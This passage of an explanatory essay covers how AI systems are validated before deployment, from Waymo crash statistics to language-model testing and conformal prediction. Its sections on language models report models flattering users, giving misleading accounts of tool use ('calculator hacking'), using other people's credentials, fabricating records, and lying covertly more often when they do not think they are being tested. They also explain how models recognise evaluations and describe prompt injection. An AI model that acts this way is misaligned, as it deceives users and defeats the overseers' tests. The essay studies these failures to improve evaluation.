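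Waymo has an interest in the result, so outside checks are valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), handled unreported crashes differently. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75). The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the cars.

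The choice of benchmark for human drivers can make a great difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts its cars serve, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's method and about 76 percent fewer by the IIHS method.

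Insurance claims give a similar result. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, summarises a study of 25.3 million driverless miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. Those miles led to nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, 88 and 92 percent fewer than for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, and finds its results consistent with Waymo's.

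Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The insurance study largely answers the point about old cars, because the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent against the newest human-driven models. Whether average drivers are the right comparison depends on the question being asked. Replacing an average driver with a Waymo car seems to prevent injuries. But as Teoh and colleagues point out, having fewer crashes than people doesn't make a car "safe", and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

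Some of the reduction in injuries is probably due to Waymo cars driving empty, with nobody inside to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no occupants, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars can't explain most of the reduction, because crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

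### Deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but their figure assumes no deaths over that distance. According to *Data*, an Arizona news article on Waymo's figures, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo car was at fault, but the statistics for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver wasn't at fault.

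Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. A rough calculation supports this. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (This is higher than 1.09 partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car.) At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by now. They have been in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be a 15 percent chance of three or fewer fatal crashes. The chance of one or none would be about 2 percent.

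The serious injuries are better evidence, since about 58 such crashes were expected and three occurred. Whatever prevents serious injuries probably prevents deaths too. Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation included only crashes that human drivers had, and the software may have different ones.

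The record is therefore strong evidence that the cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets, and somewhat weaker evidence about deaths. It counts only crashes, so it leaves out incidents such as the one during the San Francisco power cut, when stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance. Koopman similarly warned in Infobae that safety dashboards with aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

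### The next city and the next rare event

In Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's website presents this as a 100 percent reduction. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, while the human benchmark is 0.22, so the Atlanta data don't yet show that the cars are safer than human drivers there on this measure. The data do clearly show a lower rate of crashes causing any injury, at 0.81 per million miles against 6.44 for human drivers.

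Waymo's injury rate also gives some reason to expect good results in the next city. It varies little across the company's five areas, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, although the human benchmark varies more than threefold. But Waymo acknowledges that all five areas get hardly any snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

An overall crash rate can hide poor performance in rare situations. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash in May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but after passing traffic hid the officer from view, it drove on and hit another vehicle. If such a situation came up once every ten million miles and the cars got it wrong a quarter of the time, it would have caused about seven crashes in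 Waymo's whole history. That is too few to change the overall comparison with human drivers, even though the cars would be far worse than people at obeying an officer they can no longer see.

### The next software version

Waymo's figures combine all the versions of its software since the service began. Jang treats each release as an abrupt change in risk, because the software of mid-2024 is in effect a different driver from that of mid-2023. Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly four million a week. At that rate, if a new version were judged only on its own miles, about four weeks without causing a serious injury would be enough to show that it causes fewer of them than human drivers do. For deaths, it would take about eight months without causing one.

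This evidence is available only after the new version is driving among the public. Showing that the new version is as safe as the old one also takes more data than showing that it is safer than human drivers. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, people would notice, because there would be about 20 in four weeks instead of 10. Doubling the rate of serious-injury crashes would be harder to notice, because it would add only about one every five months.

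Before release, the company has to rely on evidence from earlier versions. Suppose its assessors are 95 percent sure that the old version's failure rate is below some limit, and 90 percent sure that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, these two doubts add up, and the assessors can be only 85 percent sure that the new version is below the limit. Another billion miles with the old version would raise this to almost 90 percent. Going higher would require better evidence about the change itself, such as simulations and replays of old incidents.

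Jang's method, which he designed for insurers, estimates how much to borrow. The logarithm of the crash rate is modelled as a general level plus an adjustment for the city, one for the software version and one for the combination. In the simplest case, with cities only, the weight on a city's own record is

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1),

where N is its number of crashes and τ measures how much the logarithms of the rates differ between cities. The remaining weight, 1 − Z, goes to the general level. The same reasoning applies to versions. If τ is 0.5 and a new version has had four crashes, Z is one half. Should its own rate be 1.2 crashes per million miles and the general level 0.6, the estimate is about 0.85. After 36 crashes, Z rises to 0.9 and the version's own record dominates.

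Jang applied the full model to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. The model gave each city's own record between 12 and 46 percent of the weight, and using data from the other cities gave much better predictions than treating each city alone. The model can also give more weight to similar cities, using a measure of similarity learned from road layouts, population and past crashes. Jang calculates that detecting whether this helps would require data from about twelve cities.

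With so few cities, the results depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about τ beforehand. A standard assumption gave predictions for new cities that ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose a narrower one. For software, the corresponding assumption is that the next release will differ from the earlier ones about as much as they differed from one another. An insurer with many customers can be wrong about this occasionally and raise its prices afterwards, but the engineers who approve the release have to judge whether this particular update is ordinary.

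## Language models and agents in tests and in use

The developers of a new language model also have to judge whether an update is ordinary, but unlike a taxi company, they can argue that few requests will be of a new kind. Large language models learn from much of the text on the public internet, including chemistry lectures, programming manuals and divorce advice. If the training data contain nearly everything people write about, Premise 3 (that an open environment produces inputs from outside the tested distribution) would hardly matter for these models, even if it matters for a pedestrian detector trained without pictures of snow.

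Some evidence supports this. Miller and colleagues found that image models not fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy than expected on its rebuilt test set. Zhou and colleagues' instance-level forecasts still worked, though less well, on whole benchmarks the forecaster had never seen.

People's requests also seem to change slowly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested three of the company's GPT-5-series models on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The paper compared how often the models misbehaved in the test, for example by deceiving the user about a tool, with how often they did so in real use after release. The two rates differed by a factor of 2.44 on average. With recent conversations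 the factor was 1.75, so the older ones were only slightly worse evidence of how the models would behave in use.

### What the web leaves out

The argument is weaker for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line, reading the results and choosing the next step. An agent working in a company encounters half-finished code, private databases and rules about who may change what, none of which the company has published. Other inputs are new because something happened after training ended. For example, a cabinet reshuffle can change the right answer to "Who is the finance minister?" A web search can supply the new name, but then the model's performance also depends on the search tool.

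Tools, like road conditions, combine in more ways than developers can test. A model that has learned what each tool does may well handle an unfamiliar combination, but developers who rely on this are assuming that the model has learned it.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to make a serious mistake. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent's task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files or settings that earlier calls have changed. If an agent has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, about 26 percent of 300-step tasks will contain at least one. In practice, one mistake can also lead the agent into a strange situation that nobody could have recorded by watching a different agent. In its advice on long-running models, OpenAI therefore recommends that tests match real tasks in kind and length.

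Even where the argument is right about training, it doesn't help much with validation. Developers can't tell what the model will do when a user raises a topic just from knowing that the topic appears somewhere in trillions of words. If the training data contain nearly everything, they probably also contain the tests.

### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, is a form of the leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan documented in 17 scientific fields. People post benchmark questions and answers online, and developers collect them with other text for training. A correct answer may then show only that the model has memorised it.

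SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a repair, which automatic tests then check. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6 percent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, and in September the research organisation Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

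The auditors picked problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to all 500. Still, on about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, a model could write a good repair and get no credit.

The two faults also make each other worse. If a test accepts only repairs that use a function name the description doesn't mention, a model that works from the description will probably fail, while one that has memorised the published repair will pass. Among the best models, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory of published repairs. A lead of two percentage points is ten problems, far fewer than the 82 doubtful ones.

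Developers can write new problems and keep them private, which prevents leaks for a while but doesn't ensure correct marking. The benchmark is called "Verified" because software developers had already screened its problems for this kind of fault.

### An update that passed its tests

Scoring tests correctly does not help with a behaviour that no test measures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, attributes this behaviour to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

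In its account of the episode, OpenAI said that its offline tests, which it runs without live users, had generally looked good, and that users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

This failure occurred when people were sending ordinary messages, so novel inputs don't explain it. The trial gave the company some data from real use, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The problem was what "perform as required" meant in practice, which CSET had identified as the open question in NIST's definition of reliability.

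### When a model recognises a test

A bridge carries a lorry in the same way whether or not engineers are measuring it. A language model may not, because its input can contain signs of a test. Let z stand for the model's interpretation of its situation, as far as its written reasoning reveals one. For a given task x, its chance of success in a given setting is

P(success) = Σ P(z | setting) × P(success | x, z),

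where the sum runs over the possible interpretations. Test and use can therefore give different results even when x is exactly the same.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from six groups of tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of the records from real conversations. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

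This shows that the model can recognise a test when someone asks. In its reasoning during the work itself, it mentioned being tested for alignment (good behaviour) in 26.8 percent of runs in one suite of alignment tests, 1.2 percent in another and 0.018 percent in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies a broader habit, which is reasoning about how someone grades or oversees a task, beyond what the task itself mentions. According to OpenAI, metagaming increased during some of the training meant to improve the abilities of o3 and later models. Williams and colleagues found it in 62 and 76 percent of GPT-5.2's runs in the two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.12 percent of its real conversations.

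Anthropic's models and newer OpenAI models may also recognise when they are being tested. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

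Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed references to being tested from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added such references. This suggests that safety tests make models look better than they are.

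### Lower scores in tests than in use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in a safety evaluation and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluation than in real use.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison between an evaluation of whether agents respect warnings and real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the evaluation. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the evaluation runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases.

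A likely reason is that the models often misjudged what the evaluation was testing. Agents also have to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the agent. Suppose an agent finds a note in a file that says "Do not run this script on the live database." It should obey the note in a test of respecting warnings, but in a test of resisting prompt injection it should usually ignore instructions it finds in files. The models succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs when they identified the true aim in their reasoning, and in 22.8 percent when they named prompt injection instead.

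That comparison doesn't establish the cause, because the warnings that were easiest to interpret may also have been the easiest to respect. So Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being tested produced no significant change. Its success rose substantially when they named the test's correct aim and fell substantially when they named a wrong one. They conclude that a belief about a test's aim can change behaviour, but that awareness of being tested doesn't necessarily do so.

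The experiment supports the part about aims better than the part about awareness. The models already mentioned a test unprompted in most evaluation runs, so telling them about it may have added little. The sentence "this tests whether you respect warnings" is also close to an instruction to respect warnings, so part of its effect may be ordinary obedience. Infobae also reports the study's own caveats that the evaluation matches real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

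The two studies can both be right. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested can easily work out that lying is the wrong answer, whereas the right response to a suspicious note depends on what is being tested. So developers can't assume that awareness of being tested always raises scores or always lowers them.

They also can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed amount. If the next model scored 50 percent on the evaluation, gaps like these six would mean a success rate in use of anywhere from about 60 to 87 percent. In a December 2026 account of its methods, OpenAI says that models with better evaluation scores still tended to do better in use. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, the score seems more useful for comparing models than for predicting how well each will do.

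### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid many signs of a test by using real conversations. Williams and colleagues do this in their main method, deployment simulation. They take conversations between users and an existing model, remove the identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model then checks these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If 30 answers in 100,000 show a certain kind, the team forecasts the same rate after release. Once the new model is in use, they measure the actual rate in the same way.

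The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed the forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. The replayed conversations contained few signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 percent of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

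When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent). OpenAI's standard tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in seven (54 percent), about the rate expected by chance. If the cases were independent, 12 out of 13 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 64 to nearly 100 percent. The standard tests cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. When misaligned actions were included, the simulation's predictions were right in 84 percent of cases.

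OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error of its forecasts as a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might have a forecast of 15 or about 7. That is useful, but for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well and took much less work. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and had no overall advantage on the measure the team had chosen in advance. Where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was closer in 8 of 11 cases, but developers don't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

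The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The team then had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Because the user requests came from that same deployment, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, which supports the idea that ordinary requests to a chatbot don't change much from one model to the next.

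Replaying conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the simulated answers would have detected it before release. They acknowledge that this is only one, fairly common behaviour.

For agents, the simulation also has to imitate tools, because an unreleased model could do real damage if it acted on live systems. The team had a second language model invent the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. They then showed a judge, also a language model, pairs of real and simulated records from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. The judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5 percent of the time (50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart). However, the team had improved the simulator over eight rounds against judges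 of this kind. In its December account, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the invented responses can still reveal a simulation, and that models are getting better at noticing them.

In all of these studies, OpenAI reported on its own models, using its own records. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see such conversations. They could use WildChat instead, but OpenAI also ran the trial of that approach, so the result still needs independent confirmation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but they used deliberately difficult scenarios, and OpenAI cautioned that the results were not directly representative of misbehaviour in the real world.

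### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations, but it would happen about a hundred times in a billion real ones.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast some of these failures before anyone sees them. A model that usually refuses a dangerous query may still comply once in a million attempts. They call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, and use it to rank queries by risk even if none has produced a harmful answer yet. Making a million attempts would be slow, so in most experiments they calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text.

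Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. This is roughly what to expect of the worst query among n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many queries per failure, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful text about once in 60 attempts.

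Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses were much larger. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

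The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when people study a refusal and then change their approach, and the experiments did not include such people.

Even when test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, a small sample can miss the queries that matter. Suppose one query in 20,000 is in a language in which the model complies half the time. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 95 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case its ten riskiest queries would not reveal the danger. A set of 90,000 real queries would almost certainly include at least one.

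*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a given query leads to a harmful answer. The method steers the model towards harmful answers so that they become common enough to count. It then weights each answer by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the steered one. This does not require knowing what users will ask, but the estimates apply only to the queries supplied.

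OpenAI's December account describes a search in which AI agents with a lot of computing power alter tasks and situations until a model misbehaves. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a job, and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Because the search doesn't depend on past queries, it can discover failures that no past conversation contained. It can't show how common the failures will be, because the agents choose the situations.

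### Past use is still past

According to the December account, OpenAI can't put a model in every situation it might encounter and has to rely on proxies. Real conversations are a better proxy than invented ones in several ways. They contain the requests people make, in roughly the right proportions, and fewer signs that the model is being tested. Developers can also keep recent conversations out of training more easily than a benchmark that has been on the internet for years.

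But Williams and colleagues used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and they excluded business accounts, programmers' direct use of the models and any conversation with an attached file. An attached spreadsheet with an unusual layout could therefore cause an error that the simulation would never show, however many conversations the team replayed.

The simulation also stops after a single answer. In preliminary experiments, continuing for several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That finding may not hold for a behaviour like flattery, which can change what a person writes over the following weeks. The simulation uses conversations people had with the old model, and their reactions to the new one can't be observed before its release.

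Users' requests can also change while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was deployed than between successive models, though OpenAI's own adjustments to the service may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations to reduce the error from gradual changes. They don't claim that their results would hold after a sudden expansion of what models can do. For example, if a company lets its agent make bank payments for the first time, none of the earlier conversations it can replay will include an agent with that ability.

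## Guarantees that rest on assumptions about deployment

A company that gives its agent a new ability can't replay conversations in which an agent used it, so it has to make assumptions about deployment. With the right assumptions, it can use one of several methods to prove a guarantee that holds if the assumptions are true. These methods differ most in whether anyone can check the assumptions before release.

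### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers large enough to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, which takes a trained model and some labelled examples that were not used to train it. The paper uses about 500 examples, but 19 are enough to show the steps for an animal classifier.

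1. Score the held-out examples. Each photograph's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad mistake.
2. Take the adjusted quantile. For n examples and a coverage of 1 − α, sort the scores and pick the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three highest scores are 0.61, 0.70 and 0.93, the threshold is 0.70.
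3. For a new photograph, output every label whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives "dog" 0.50, "coyote" 0.35 and "bear" 0.10, the output is the set {dog, coyote}.

This works if the 20 photographs (the 19 old ones and the new one) are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new photograph's score, calculated with its correct label, is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among the 20 scores (ignoring ties). The set contains the correct label exactly when that rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90 percent.

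The proof doesn't depend on the model, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible one. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets will be random collections of labels, just large enough to reach 90 percent coverage. The guarantee is therefore easy to get, but the sets are small enough to be useful only if the model is good.

The 90 percent is an average over both the possible choices of held-out photographs and all new photographs. With only 19 held-out photographs, the true coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from 90 percent by six or seven percentage points. With 1,000, the difference is about one point. Coverage can also vary between kinds of photographs. If 95 percent of new photographs show dry weather and 5 percent show rain, the sets could contain the correct label 92 percent of the time in dry weather and 52 percent of the time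 in rain.

Developers can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for each condition. But with eight or fewer snowy examples, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, so no finite threshold is high enough. The prediction set for snow then has to contain every label, which makes it valid but useless.

These guarantees depend on exchangeability, which is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption but fails for the same reasons. A developer can check whether the held-out photographs are exchangeable with one another, but not whether next year's will be exchangeable with them. The assumption is often doubtful from the start for language models. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, describes it as incompatible with how most models generate text, because each word depends on the words before it.

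### How coverage degrades under shift

If deployment differs only a little from development, the guarantee weakens gradually. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the coverage gap, the amount by which coverage falls short of its target. For independent examples,

coverage gap ≤ 2 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the i-th held-out example and that of the new one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

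If every distance is 0.03, a target of 90 percent still guarantees coverage of about 84 percent. If snow makes up a tenth of the deployment distribution and none of the held-out examples, every distance is at least 0.1, and the formula guarantees at most about 70 percent. A direct calculation gives a higher guarantee in this case. If the other nine tenths of the inputs are distributed as before, the prediction sets cover 90 percent of them, which is 81 percent of all inputs even if the sets fail on all the snow. Both calculations require the developer to know how common snow will be.

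Barber and colleagues also let the developer give some examples more weight, usually the recent ones. Suppose the distribution drifts by a distance of 0.0001 a day and the company has one labelled example from each of the last 1,000 days. With equal weights, the coverage gap can be as large as 10 points. If each example counts 1 percent less than the one from the following day, the limit falls to about 2 points. But the method then effectively uses about 100 examples instead of 1,000, so the threshold is less precise. Giving every old example a weight of zero removes the gap completely, but the set then contains every possible answer.

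Ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell far below the 90 percent target for a long stretch of Australian electricity-use records, while the weighted version stayed close to it. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is meaningless if the distances are large, and that users need some prior idea of how the data change. Gradual drift is a reasonable assumption about electricity demand, but it would have been a poor one about respiratory illness in early 2020.

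### Adaptive thresholds

Once a system is in use and the correct answers start to come in, its operators can adjust the threshold as they go. In adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, the threshold q rises after every miss and falls slightly after every success:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η × (e(t) − α).

Here e(t) is 1 if the set in round t missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, and η is the step size. Adding up the steps shows that the number of misses minus the target number equals the net change in the threshold divided by η. If scores lie between 0 and B, the threshold can't move far outside that range, because a threshold above B admits every answer and so produces no misses. The number of misses therefore differs from the target by at most (B + η)/η after any number of rounds.

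With B = 1 and η = 0.05, this is 21. Over 1,000 rounds, there will be between 79 and 121 misses, even if an adversary chooses the data. This guarantee requires no assumption about the distribution, much like Schurz's meta-induction.

The remaining guarantee covers only the long-run average, and it requires someone to supply the correct answer after every round. The misses could all fall on the same kind of input. Suppose a threshold of 0.70 is enough by day but at least 1 is needed at night. Each miss raises the threshold by 0.045, so a car would make seven dangerous errors in a row at night before the threshold reached a safe level.

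*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that controlling the long-run miss rate too tightly makes prediction sets worse even when the data never change. An ideal method with a 10 percent miss rate would make 1,000 misses in 10,000 rounds, give or take about 30 by chance. A method required to stay within 21 of that target has to offset some of this chance variation by deliberately making some sets too large or too small. The paper considers rules that require the gap between the actual and target miss rates to shrink in proportion to 1/T^β after T rounds. If β is at most 1/2, a method can satisfy the rule and still do as well as ordinary conformal prediction on unchanging data, up to a constant factor, but larger values of β make it do worse.

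Newer variants are mostly designed to adapt faster. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how past errors enter the calculation but updates the coverage level in the same way, so the guarantee is the same. All of these methods need the true outcome before they can correct for an error. The National Academies note that the true path of a car or pedestrian is available within seconds of a prediction, so this kind of correction suits traffic forecasts well, but not a model that predicts whether someone will develop cancer within five years.

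### Detecting what is new

A system that could detect unfamiliar inputs could leave those cases to a person. A neural network turns each image into an internal representation, a list of numbers that summarises the image for the task. A novelty detector compares a new image's representation with those of known objects and flags the image if its representation is far from all of them.

Networks learn to represent only what their training requires, which is why the National Academies call them "lazy". Suppose a network learns to tell cars from lorries by length, with cars at around 4.5 metres and lorries at around 12. A 30-metre tram is 18 metres longer than the nearest known vehicle, so it is flagged as novel. A horse-drawn carriage 4.6 metres long passes for a car, because nothing in the training images required the network to represent horses. A novel object goes undetected if it differs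 from familiar ones only in ways that never varied in the training data. Developers can train on more varied images, but this doesn't guarantee that they have included every kind of variation that will matter.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to separate three kinds of gap. A Chinese sign is outside the operational domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain but barely present in the training data. There may also be signs that the training data contain but the network has failed to learn. A detector that measures distance from the training images may miss this third kind, since they aren't unusual.

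Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn a good detector. Suppose, for example, that a few of the dogs in a training set look like wolves. If the novel animals are wolves, the best detector flags everything wolf-like, despite a few false alarms. If they are foxes, the best detector lets the wolf-like dogs through. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from them which detector to choose.

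Fang also finds that the conditions these impossibility theorems require may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in some practical settings. In the example, it would be enough if novel animals never looked like any of the familiar dogs. But this is an assumption about inputs that nobody has collected.

Testing the detector poses the same difficulty. Engineers can hold back some known novelties, train on more and more of the others, and extrapolate the falling error rate. But this assumes that known novelties represent future ones, which nobody can test before deployment.

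Even a detector with a known error rate can be hard to use. Suppose it catches 95 percent of novel inputs and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is novel. It will raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 inputs, with about one of them genuine. A radiology department might accept this if each alarm just sends a scan to a doctor who would have read it anyway, but a driverless taxi that stopped at every alarm would stop too often to be useful.

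### Learners that certify single predictions

A stronger approach is to give an answer only where it is provably correct and abstain everywhere else. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that do this. The learner starts with a family of possible rules, H, and keeps every rule that fits the training data. It certifies a prediction if all the remaining rules give the same answer.

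Suppose engineers know that a shelf holds every load up to some limit and breaks under every heavier one, but they don't know the limit. In tests it holds 70 kilograms and breaks at 90. Every rule that fits these results predicts that the shelf will hold 20 kilograms and break at 500, although nobody has tried either load. Between 70 and 90 kilograms, the rules give different predictions, so the learner abstains.

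The certificate is valid for any single input, however unlike the training data that input is, so it remains valid under any shift in the mix of inputs. If inputs in deployment differ from the training data more than expected, the learner abstains more often but doesn't make more mistakes.

The guarantee requires that the true rule belongs to H and stays the same. If damp can make the shelf break under a light load, the certificate for 20 kilograms is wrong. Training data can refute this assumption if no rule in H fits them, but they can't confirm it. Engineers can trust it for shelves because they understand what makes a shelf break.

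For pedestrians, H has to be very large if it is to contain the true rule, and a large H leads to abstention. If it contains every conceivable rule, some of those that fit the daytime images will disagree about any given night image, as in the proof with worlds A and B, and the learner can certify nothing at night. Balcan and colleagues give a formula for how much it can certify. On average, the certified share of inputs in use is at least

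1 − Θε − δ.

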